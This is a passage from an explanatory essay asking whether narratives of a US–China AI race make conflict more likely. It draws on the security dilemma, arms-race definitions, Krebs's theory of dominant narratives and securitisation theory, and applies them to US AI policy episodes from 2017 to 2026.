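# Do Narratives of Technological Competition Make Conflict More Likely?

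## What the question asks: narratives, technology races and conflict

A race narrative is the story that rival states are competing for a technological lead that will bring the winner lasting power. Politicians and newspapers told it about battleships before the First World War and about missiles and spacecraft during the Cold War. Since about 2017 they have told it about artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) opens with this remark. By July 2025 the US government had named its plan for AI "Winning the AI Race". The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* counts more than 90 federal actions in the plan.

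In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), two researchers at the University of Cambridge, asked whether talk of a technology race could be dangerous even if no one is racing. They distinguished the dangers of the narrative, of a real race, and of someone winning it. People who believe they are in a winner-takes-all contest have less patience for slow deliberation about how to govern a technology and start to see foreign colleagues as opponents, and their talk may set off a real race. In a real race, developers who fear coming second cut corners on safety and governance, and the risk of conflict rises. Winning would concentrate power in whichever group held the technology.

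The same paper sketches other ways to talk about AI. One is to present its development as a shared effort towards goals that most countries have. Another is to stress that every country has an interest in AI being safe in critical settings, wherever the system comes from. A third is to present responsible development as the way to keep the public's trust.

Others soon took up the claim that the story alone can do harm. Thilo Hagendorff, in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), wrote that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precaution, cooperation and dialogue between research groups less likely. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, argued in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Killer Apps* (2019) that the real danger for each country is that the perception of a race will prompt everyone to rush out unsafe systems, not that it will fall behind.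 All three works reason from incentives, and none tests whether hearing the story changes how people behave.

### Narrative, frame and metaphor

A narrative is an account that links past, present and expected events through characters and a plot, and so suggests what should happen next. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the advertisement led to a letter, which warned that China's capabilities were surging and America risked falling behind, and offered a five-point plan to win. Together they form a complete narrative, with two characters (America and China), a lead under threat, and an outcome the reader can still influence.

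A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some of its features prominent, and a narrative may contain several frames. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on AI in May 2025, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle" developers with European-style rules, as the legal publication Lawfare reports. This frame emphasizes that rules slow developers down and leaves out the harms that rules might prevent.

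"Space race" is the usual metaphor for AI. Inga Ulnicane objects to it in *Against the new space race*, partly because it makes technology look like a zero-sum game (one side's gain is the other's loss) and partly because it pressures governments to regulate less. People who use the metaphor also assume that AI development has a finishing line, as a race does, but whether it has one is a question of fact.

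Political actors often tell stories in order to change how others behave, at home and abroad. Alister Miskimmon, Ben O'Loughlin and Laura Roselle named these strategic narratives in their 2013 book of that title, and distinguished three levels:

- **The international system:** how the world works and who its main players are. In July 2025 Washington published an AI framework built on technological supremacy, and within days Beijing published one that called for international cooperation. Davutoğlu, in *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, reads the pair as a contest over the future international order.
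- **Identity:** what kind of state one's own is. The US plan's aim to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI takes it for granted that dominance is already America's.
- **Particular issues:** why a given policy is necessary. Cruz's case against European-style rules belongs here.

The levels reinforce one another. A listener who already accepts that two powers are contesting the world, and that America is its natural leader, needs little persuading that one more safety rule is too great a burden.

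### Four things that people call conflict

"Conflict" covers at least four outcomes, and evidence about one of them is weak evidence about the others.

*Economic rivalry* is competition for markets, talent and supplies, using tools such as subsidies, tariffs and export controls. Much of what people call the AI race is economic rivalry. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that the leading companies are pursuing profit, not building weapons, and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of their success. *Arming* is buying or developing military capabilities with a rival in mind. A *militarised crisis* begins when one government threatens, displays or uses force against another. *War* is sustained combat between organised forces. The Correlates of War project, whose data much of the statistical research relies on, sets the threshold at 1,000 battle deaths within twelve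 months.

Two states can stop at any of these points. The United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for four decades and went through several crises, including over Berlin and Cuba, without going to war with each other. So a finding that race talk leads to export controls, or even to bigger military budgets, does not show whether it makes war more likely.

### The security dilemma

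A state that wants only to be safe can end up in a contest that makes it less safe. Suppose it buys missiles to defend itself. Its neighbour can see the missiles but not the intention behind them, so the neighbour buys missiles too. The first state, knowing its own motives are peaceful, takes this as a sign of hostility and buys more. In this situation, called the security dilemma, the steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe and provoke it to respond. When each side's defensive response confirms the other's fear, the result is a spiral.

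Scharre argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that this describes military competition in AI better than "arms race" does. In his example, one side automates its forces to react faster, the other has to automate to keep up, and both may end up with wars that move too fast for their leaders to control. The First World War offers a loose precedent. Fear of French work on poison gas spurred Germany's interest in chemical weapons, and soldiers on both sides suffered more without either army gaining a significant advantage.

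Scharre also cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who cautions that making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, since it may deter an attack. The problem is how the rival reacts, and arming is sometimes the rational choice even when the rival will arm in return.

Uncertainty about intentions is enough to create a security dilemma, even without a race narrative. But such a narrative can make the dilemma worse by replacing that uncertainty with the most alarming assumption, that the other side is out to win and its caution is only a disguise or a delay.

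### Arms race or innovation race

Scharre's case against the term "arms race" relies on Michael Wallace's 1979 definition. Under that definition, two or more states must show abnormal growth in military spending at the same time, because of their rivalry rather than domestic politics. Their policies must also be heavily interdependent and their capabilities roughly comparable. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, possibly reaching 20 or 25. Scharre grants that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions on interdependence and capability, but they do not meet the one on spending. Bloomberg Government estimated US defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of a budget of more than $700 billion.

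Scharre's figure is AI's share of the budget, while Wallace's test concerns growth, and a small item can grow quickly and still be small. But the share does show that AI could have added little to the total. To lift the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5 to 10 per cent in a single year, AI would have had to add $35 billion, seven times the Bloomberg estimate.

Scharre's conclusion probably still holds for the United States and China in 2026, but his 2020 percentage is no longer a good reason for it. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget, which is higher than in 2020 but still far too little to drive an arms race. He called the contest an "adoption competition", won by the military that learns to use the technology. The wider context has changed more than AI's share of the budget. Chatham House (2026) describes a boom in defence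 technology and in AI with both civilian and military uses, and expects the race to involve more countries and be treated more as a matter of national security. In January 2026 Trump called for a military budget of $1.5 trillion for 2027, against about $1 trillion the year before. That rise would exceed Wallace's threshold for one country, however much of it went to AI. But Wallace requires both sides to exceed the threshold, and China's announced increases have been about 7 per cent, which is below it.

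Economists speak of an innovation race when firms compete to invent something first. Stefka Schmid, Daniel Lambach, Carlo Diehl and Christian Reuter find that term too narrowly economic for AI. In *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (2025), they propose a category between an arms race and an innovation race, the "geopolitical innovation race". A German summary by three of them, *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (2025), sets out four ways it differs from an arms race.

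| | Arms race | Geopolitical innovation race |
|---|---|---|
| Pay-offs | One side's gain is the other's loss, or both lose | Both can gain by cooperating, though each also seeks an edge |
| Actors | States that act as single units | Networks of firms, state bodies and researchers, which states try to steer |
| Motives | Security | Security, wealth and status together |
| View of the technology | A weapon | A key technology whose meaning governments leave open |

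The evidence comes from 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. All three powers present AI more often as a source of growth or social change than as a weapon, though weapons do appear and one Chinese document mentions "killer bees". All three also play down how much their own research depends on ties abroad. Schmid and colleagues conclude that politicians should drop the arms-race metaphor because it carries a risk of escalation. The strategy papers cannot establish that risk, because they record what governments chose to publish, and those that the summary cites date from 2017 to 2021, before the second Trump administration drew state and industry closer together.

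*The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, treats AI as two competitions and holds that the one between the United States and China is "genuinely first-past-the-post". On that view, the race narrative is accurate rather than misleading, at least for those two countries.

### From story to war, and the other story

For a race narrative to make war more likely, it must first change policy. The policy, or the narrative itself, must then provoke the rival, the two sides' responses must grow into a race, and the race must raise the chance of war.

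Different authors have defended different steps from narrative to conflict. On the step from story to policy, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the arms-race narrative as a central argument against regulating AI in the United States. Some officials go further and treat AI as a threat grave enough to justify measures outside normal politics, which scholars call securitisation. On the rival's response, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Ó hÉigeartaigh's later conclusion that "US-associated actors" built and promoted almost all of the story of a US–China race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability), and adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) then argues that when one state races towards AI of general human ability, its opponents become more likely to race too. On the last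 step, Katzke (2025) lists great-power conflict among the dangers of a race to superintelligence, along with loss of control over the AI and concentration of power.

The full sequence is less likely than any single step in it. If each of the four steps followed from the one before it half the time (an invented figure), the whole sequence would happen about one time in sixteen. Even that probability would matter a great deal if the result were a war between nuclear powers. The narrative can also reinforce itself, because a rival's decision to race in response to it becomes evidence that it was right. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that contributors to a 2026 Cambridge anthology think the arms-race frame is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

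Even a complete chain from narrative to conflict would not prove that the narrative made conflict more likely. That depends on whether the same states would have acted differently under another narrative. The United States and China could have had the same chips, budgets and quarrel over Taiwan, but leaders who spoke of AI as their predecessors spoke of electricity. If those leaders would have imposed the same export controls and bought the same weapons, the race narrative made no difference to those decisions.

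The answer depends partly on which game the two rivals are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so its beliefs about the other's plans do not affect its choice. A narrative could still matter, but only by changing what the players want or what they think winning is worth. In an assurance game, each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to, so a story about the rival's intentions can change whether they race.

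Jacobsen and Liebetrau tie the risk of an AI arms race to a vision of technological superiority that has dominated US military thinking since the Second Offset Strategy of the 1970s, when the Pentagon set out to counter larger Soviet forces with better technology. If they are right, removing the word "race" from speeches would leave the main cause in place. But that vision is also a narrative, an older one about what kind of country the US is and how it wins. The counterfactual therefore has a weak version, in which leaders change their vocabulary, and a strong version, in which they change their idea of what makes their country safe. Evidence for the strong version would not show that a change of vocabulary is enough.

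The story and the policies may also share a common cause. He and Heeks report the criticism that the story of US–China rivalry serves the commercial interests of technology firms and defence contractors. Firms that profit from light regulation and military contracts have reason both to tell the story and to lobby for the policies directly, so the two would appear together even if the story persuaded nobody. To separate the story's effect from that of the interests, a researcher has to vary the story while holding the interests fixed, as an experiment can, or find historical cases in which the story changed while the balance of power stayed much the same.

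## How narratives justify some policies and rule out others

A company can ask for lighter regulation in private, but the politician who grants it has to defend the decision in public. Few voters would accept the company's profits as a reason, while many would accept the goal of beating China. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer.

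In political science, legitimation means publicly justifying a policy with reasons that an audience accepts. If politicians need such reasons, a race narrative can affect policy even when the politicians repeating it do not believe it. Ronald Krebs argues in *Narrative and the Making of US National Security* (2015) that some narratives become so widely accepted that governments stop considering policies that do not fit them.

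### How a dominant narrative narrows debate

Krebs argues that leaders cannot sustain a large national-security policy for long without justifying it to the public, and that they cannot justify every policy they might like. Most of their justifications refer to events abroad, but people have to agree on what an event means before anyone can use it as a reason. People may see a new Chinese AI model as a threat, a commercial nuisance or a scientific advance, depending on the story in which they place it.

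Usually several narratives compete, but occasionally one becomes dominant. Anyone can still reject it, though only niche audiences will take them seriously. Politicians who want a wider hearing therefore accept the narrative and argue about how best to act on it. Policies that nobody can defend in its terms drop out of the debate without anyone censoring them.

For example, when Americans debated sending more troops to Iraq in 2007, President George W. Bush called the plan a "surge" and many Democrats called it an escalation. They also disagreed about whether Iraq was suffering sectarian strife or a civil war, but both sides accepted that terrorists had forced a war on the United States on 11 September 2001. Krebs argues that when Democrats attacked the Iraq War as a distraction from the real war on terror, they strengthened the narrative that had justified the invasion.

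Krebs argues that a narrative becomes dominant when three conditions coincide. The times must be unsettled, so that several accounts of the world are respectable. A speaker with authority, usually the president in America, must take up one of those accounts. The speaker must also tell a story instead of weighing costs and benefits. All three conditions held when Bush spoke after the September 11 attacks. By 2007 the times were no longer unsettled, and Bush could not get the public to prefer "strife" to "civil war".

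Krebs (2017), in *Why Trump Won't Write the Next American National Security Narrative*, applied the same conditions to Donald Trump and predicted that he would fail to set a narrative. Krebs's reasons were that both parties still believed in American leadership and alliances, and that Trump's speeches contained more bluster than storytelling. The forecast has held up poorly on China, because Trump seems to have helped set that narrative. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) identifies his 2017 National Security Strategy as the origin of the official view that China's economic rise is an immediate military threat, and describes how Joe Biden then deepened the antagonism. Technology companies, generals and a federal commission were telling this narrative too, which suggests that the theory overstates the president's role, at least on AI.

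### When the Cold War consensus began and ended

Historians usually date the Cold War consensus, the shared American view that the country had to resist Communism across the world, from the late 1940s to the late 1960s, when the Vietnam War broke it. Krebs (2015), in *How Dominant Narratives Rise and Fall*, checked those dates against nearly 9,100 foreign-affairs editorials published in the *New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* from 1945 to 1991. The sample covered every fifth day, or every third day in years when that produced too few editorials. The two papers were ideological opposites, so a claim that both took for granted had probably become common ground.

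Coders, most of them doctoral students in political science, filled in a 14-point questionnaire for each editorial. They recorded whether the writer saw superpower competition as the central problem, whether the writer portrayed the Communist powers as expansionist or satisfied, and whether the writer thought Americans should worry about other states "going communist". A second coder also coded the first 20 editorials from each paper in each year, and the two coders agreed on 78 per cent of answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged 0.49 and was 0.23 on the lowest-scoring question.

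The Cold War consensus was shorter-lived and narrower than the usual history suggests. It did not form until well into the 1950s, and it began to erode before the United States took over the fighting in Vietnam in 1965. *Tracing the Cold War consensus* (Krebs, 2015) limits it to a shared view of the Communist adversary and of world politics as interconnected.

The narrative rose during a frustrating war in Korea and weakened after a success, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. This timing fits poorly with the common theory that a dominant narrative lasts until a disaster discredits it. Krebs explains the timing by politicians' incentives. When a war goes badly, the president loses authority and the opposition has a chance to attack, but the easiest attack is to say that the president is fighting the right enemy incompetently, which repeats the narrative. A president who has just won can depart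 from it with less political risk. In June 1963, eight months after the missile crisis, John F. Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union.

The editorials can be used to date the narrative but not to measure its effect on policy. The exact years are uncertain because the coders disagreed on more than a fifth of answers. Krebs is cautious about the effect on policy, writing that the Cold War narrative "arguably led to missed opportunities to moderate superpower rivalry".

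If the pattern carries over from wars to technology, a setback in AI would strengthen the race narrative. There is some sign of this. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to American ones although the United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022. Transformer recounts that David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, concluded that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI safety. One could instead have concluded that trying to hold China back does not work.

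### Giving way without being persuaded

Krebs and Patrick Thaddeus Jackson described a harder form of pressure, which they call rhetorical coercion, in *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms* (2007). One politician makes a demand in front of an audience, consisting of a frame and an implication (what should therefore happen). An opponent can reject the frame, or accept it and dispute the implication. If the audience would tolerate neither reply, the opponent has to give way, even if they haven't changed their mind.

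Their example is the Druze, an Arabic-speaking minority whose men serve in the Israeli army. Druze leaders argued that people who help defend the country deserve equal rights. Jewish politicians had themselves long tied citizenship to military service, so they could not easily reject that link, and they could not deny that the Druze served.

An American politician who hears that a safety rule will help China win can deny that there is a race, or accept that there is one and deny that the rule would slow America down. Leading Democrats have mostly given the second answer. When Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, launched a framework for regulating AI in 2023, he called innovation the "north star" and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead. In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden called for safeguards and said that America, not China, must lead the world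 in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* collects these and similar statements from both parties. As in the Democratic case against the Iraq War, the speakers oppose a policy while repeating the narrative used to justify it.

Politicians who depart from the narrative of competition are criticized for it. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI rules. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said that lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

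Public statements alone cannot show whether Schumer and Biden were coerced, because a politician who has no acceptable reply sounds the same as one who is convinced. Private statements are better evidence. In January 2025, reporters from the news site Axios wrote that every background conversation with Biden's most senior officials came back to China, and that the officials were "unusually blunt in private" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). Officials who were only performing for the public would be expected to relax in private, so the belief was probably sincere at the top of the Biden administration.

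### Who told the American story

The US story of an AI race took shape in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The fullest history of what followed is *When the Chips Are Down* (2026) by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, one of whom summarised it for Transformer. Its authors oppose the narrative and chose examples that support their case. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), paid for some of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy. Still, the quotations and sums of money are specific, and they show how many different requests people have used the same story to justify.

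| Year | Who | Claim | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | American firms would fall behind Chinese competitors | No curbs on innovation in areas such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | The US was not sufficiently prepared | Five times the Pentagon's AI spending, and tighter export controls |
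| 2024 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Democracies must stay ahead in AI | Allied states to build quickly and deny rivals chips |
| 2025 | Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser export controls |
| 2025 | OpenAI | American AI must prevail over the Chinese Communist Party's | Faster data-centre construction and fewer copyright limits on training data |

One official who heard Altman's claim in 2017 later concluded that it was a sales pitch. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every proposal.

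Other promoters believed the narrative and also stood to profit from it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake. Soon afterwards he launched a hedge fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. That could be cynicism, but someone who sincerely believed the argument would do the same.

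Text analyses give some idea of how common the story of AI competition was and how it spread. In 2020 and 2021, Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published two studies of how English-language articles framed AI. The first, *Mainframes*, examined more than 4,000 articles published over seven years. The number that described AI as a competition rose, but their share of all articles on AI fell because writing on other aspects of AI grew faster. These results predate ChatGPT and provide little evidence about the years since.

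*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studies the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight. It identifies "AI nationalism" as a recurring theme, which combines talk of competition between countries with the idea that lightly regulated AI expresses American values. Industry witnesses made this connection, and senators then adopted it. That order is consistent with companies having supplied the argument, but senators who already agreed with it would have responded the same way.

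### What the story was used to stop

Companies first used the race narrative mainly to resist regulation. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, opponents used it against proposals including a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. Zuckerberg's notes for the 2018 Senate hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

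California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, was the first American proposal to make companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed it anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He said the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored how risky their use was. The China argument may have made the veto easier, but Newsom did not use it to justify his decision.

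The argument failed at the federal level at least once. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that America would lose the race without it, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Even senators who talked of beating China did not think this required them to stop their own states from regulating AI.

The Trump administration then pursued much of the same agenda through the executive branch. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It therefore proposes removing regulatory barriers, building AI infrastructure faster, discouraging state AI rules and buying more AI for government, especially for the Pentagon.

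In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls the reasoning behind such measures the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. Abiri points out that this belief depends on three assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation slows developers significantly, and that going faster without safeguards makes the country safer.

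Abiri doubts all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so a lead gained by cutting rules may soon disappear while the rules stay cut. Against the second assumption, Abiri cites research in which regulation did little harm to competitiveness. However, much of that research concerns environmental rules, and a delay of a few months may matter more in AI than in car manufacturing. The third assumption looks weakest, because a model that helps users break into computer networks or build a biological weapon also endangers its own country. Supporters of deregulation seldom have to defend these assumptions in public, which is what Krebs's theory would predict if the race narrative is dominant.

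### The order that Trump postponed

On 21 May 2026 Trump postponed the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) describes the order's main provision as a voluntary framework under which companies would show the government new models before releasing them. Officials had drafted it out of concern that powerful systems, such as Anthropic's then unreleased Mythos, could threaten cybersecurity. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that nothing should "get in the way of that lead", as PBS's *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* (2026) reports.

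This is as direct a link between the race narrative and a policy decision as the public record offers, but there are other explanations. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites people familiar with the plans who said that several chief executives could not attend. PYMNTS relays reports that technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, had questioned parts of the text. Trump may have worried about China, or he may have given way to influential businessmen and cited China because that reason was acceptable in public, and legitimation theory allows for both.

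The postponement lasted less than two weeks. By 2 June Trump had signed an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats the order as a sharp turn. *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes a CNBC reporter who called it "slightly weaker" than expected. Fear of losing the lead may have delayed and weakened the review, but it did not prevent it. The order was also publicly justified by the danger of AI-assisted hacking, so officials had a security narrative besides the race.

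### Promoters who lose control of their story

People who promote a story for their own purposes may later be unable to take it back. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder uses this to explain why great powers overexpand. He argues that groups with narrow interests trade support with one another, and that each presents its own project as essential to national security. In Germany before 1914, landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which antagonised Russia, while the navy and heavy industry wanted a battle fleet, which antagonised Britain. The coalition pursued both, so Germany made more enemies than either policy would have made alone. In the last stage, which Snyder calls blowback, leaders come to believe their own propaganda, or they find that the public believes it and will punish them for backing down.

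In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate hearing that pausing AI development in the United States would only hand power to adversaries who do not share American values. But on 12 September 2026 he said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Musk, who also head American AI companies, agreed. Trump replied the next day that he did not want to lose the American lead to China, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He said "Whoever wins AI wins," according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

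That is close to what Amodei had told the Senate three years earlier. The argument had helped the companies avoid rules, but now it was an obstacle to the slowdown they wanted. Their reputation for self-interest also hurt their case. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), Trump and his allies dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving.

Snyder's theory fits these cases imperfectly. Amodei may have been sincere on both occasions, since the models of 2026 were far more capable than those of 2023. Trump might have refused a slowdown to promote investment and growth even without a Chinese rival. Snyder expected democracies to resist such myths better than imperial Germany did, because voters who bear the burden can object. The Senate's 99 votes give that view some support.

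### One story, opposite policies

Officials under Biden and Trump both said America had to beat China, but they drew opposite conclusions about chips. Several of Biden's advisers believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, might arrive soon and give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. To them, winning meant building AGI first, and the way to do that was to deny China chips.

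Some of Trump's advisers rejected the premise that AGI was near. For David Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which was a reason to sell American chips abroad. In July 2025 the administration let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier restrictions. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In December Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200.

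The argument for withholding chips persisted. A 2026 Hudson Institute analysis calls computing power China's "principal chokepoint" and cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity that year as the United States. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* describes a congressional hearing at which Representative John Moolenaar said that America had to keep "a decisive lead in the AI race" and asked why China was so desperate for American chips. Sacks could have used the same phrase, "a decisive lead", to defend selling chips to China.

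Observers disagree about whether selling chips counts as racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes the decision to allow H200 exports as a sign that the US government has not consistently raced, while Sacks presents such exports as the way to win. When a narrative can justify both a policy and its opposite, a government's belief in it is a weak predictor of what that government will do.

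In Krebs's theory, a dominant narrative sets the range of policies that leaders can defend, while interests, institutions and argument determine which of those policies they choose. Events in 2025 and 2026 partly support this. The range included withholding chips, selling them, and a voluntary review of new models, but not a slowdown or working with China. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that in early October 2026 Trump rejected calls to cooperate with Beijing on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six technology companies. Yet senior officials had been meeting almost daily to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). Officials may be willing to discuss a much wider range of policies than a president is willing to announce.

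The range of acceptable policies can also change while the narrative stays the same. When the administration asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company dared to propose giving China access to leading American hardware, according to Phenomenal World. Within months, selling chips to China was government policy, though nobody had abandoned the race. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied Trump in person, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American chips than if it had none. In effect, Huang offered a new account of what winning meant. The narrative constrained the companies in March, but that constraint soon gave way when someone with enough access and a large enough commercial interest reinterpreted the narrative.

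This fits the view of Edelman, a speaker in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, that some people on both sides see a race, but that the idea of a race does not drive most American policy. Edelman thinks Americans rely on the idea because it is simpler than the economics.

Chinese policy is further evidence that a narrative of competition does not determine which rules a government adopts. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should occupy the high ground in critical AI technologies, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* finds Beijing similarly willing to loosen rules to compete. In July 2023 regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance. But they kept mandatory security assessments and algorithm filings, which Washington would consider the kind of burden that makes a country lose the race.

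The two versions of the American story have different implications for conflict. A government that defines winning as arriving first has a reason to hold its rival back, and the rival will feel harmed whatever the motive, while a government that wants its rival as a customer has a reason to keep trading. Politicians call it a race in both versions, so counting how often they use the word would miss the difference.

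## How calling a technology a security threat permits exceptional measures

The core of securitisation is an appeal to survival. A politician who says that the country may not survive unless it acts is asking for permission to set aside the usual limits on government, whereas saying that America must beat China only gives a reason to prefer one policy to another. The appeal to survival works only if an audience accepts it.

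### How the theory works

In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver treated calling something a security problem as an act, just as saying "I promise" is making a promise rather than describing one. An official who declares something a security problem claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it". For Wæver, something becomes a security problem when the people in power declare it to be one, whether or not the danger is real.

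Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde turned this idea into a method in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the central text of what became known as the Copenhagen School. A researcher who uses it looks for four things:

- **The securitising actor:** whoever makes the claim.
- **The referent object:** the thing that the actor says is threatened, usually a state.
- **The audience:** the people who have to accept the claim.
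- **The exceptional measure:** what the actor wants to do that normal politics would not allow.

In his 2024 essay on AI, for example, Leopold Aschenbrenner is the actor and the free world is the referent object. The audience is mainly officials in Washington, and the exceptional measure is a government project to build superintelligence before China does.

Many political issues are not security issues. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes political issues as ones people can debate and contest under the usual laws and procedures. A securitising actor tries to take an issue out of this ordinary political process.

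The 1998 book lists three conditions that make success more likely, which *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) quotes and examines. First, the speaker has to follow the "grammar" of security by talking about survival and urgency. Second, the speaker needs enough authority for the audience to listen. Third, some threats are easier to present than others, as tanks massed on a border are more convincing than a trade deficit.

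The claim is only a "securitising move" until the audience accepts it, and if the audience rejects it, the securitisation has failed. For Buzan and colleagues, securitisation succeeds once the claim has enough support to make an emergency measure defensible, even if the government does not adopt one.

That low bar makes some cases hard to classify. In June 2026 the think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that Chinese AI systems were powering cyber campaigns against American infrastructure and putting Communist Party ideology into software used by millions. It also complained that the US government had not sanctioned a single Chinese AI developer since 2024. The move had probably succeeded if success means making strong measures defensible, but not if it requires the government to act.

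### Disputes about the theory

Calling something a security threat succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim, but the 1998 book barely defines the audience. A president may be addressing voters, legislators, generals and allies at once, and some of them may accept what others reject. Thierry Balzacq and other scholars argue that researchers should look for the "enabling audience", whose agreement gives the speaker the power to act. The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* illustrates this with Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Roe found that Tony Blair lacked the moral support of the public but obtained the formal support of Parliament, which was enough.

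Critics also doubt that security has to mean emergency. Much of what governments do in its name is routine, such as screening travellers and maintaining watch lists. Balzacq's definition therefore requires only that a policy be tailored to the threat, not that it be exceptional. The case for the stricter definition is that without it, "security" could cover anything a government thinks important. Wæver similarly complained that stretching the word to include welfare and development emptied it of content.

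Securitisation theory may describe securitisation without explaining it, which is a problem for anyone asking whether narratives cause conflict. Stritzel finds two ideas in the theory that do not fit together. In one, the words themselves create the speaker's authority, whatever the context. This cannot explain why the same words work for one speaker and fail for another. In the other, securitisation is a social process whose outcome depends on the speaker's position and on what the audience already believes. Stritzel prefers the social version, which can at least be tested.

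It is easy to argue in a circle about whether talk of threats changes policy. Some researchers treat a change of policy as the sign that an audience accepted the threat, so they can't also use that acceptance to explain the change. One reply is that securitization theory was never meant to be causal, and only sets out what it means for an issue to become a matter of security. That defence is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the government would have done the same thing without the talk of threats.

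### Threats and risks in American texts about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied securitization theory to 25 American documents and statements from government bodies, scientific and technical experts and organisations, and two news outlets (CNN and the *New York Times*). They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "threat" and "regulation", and recorded how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

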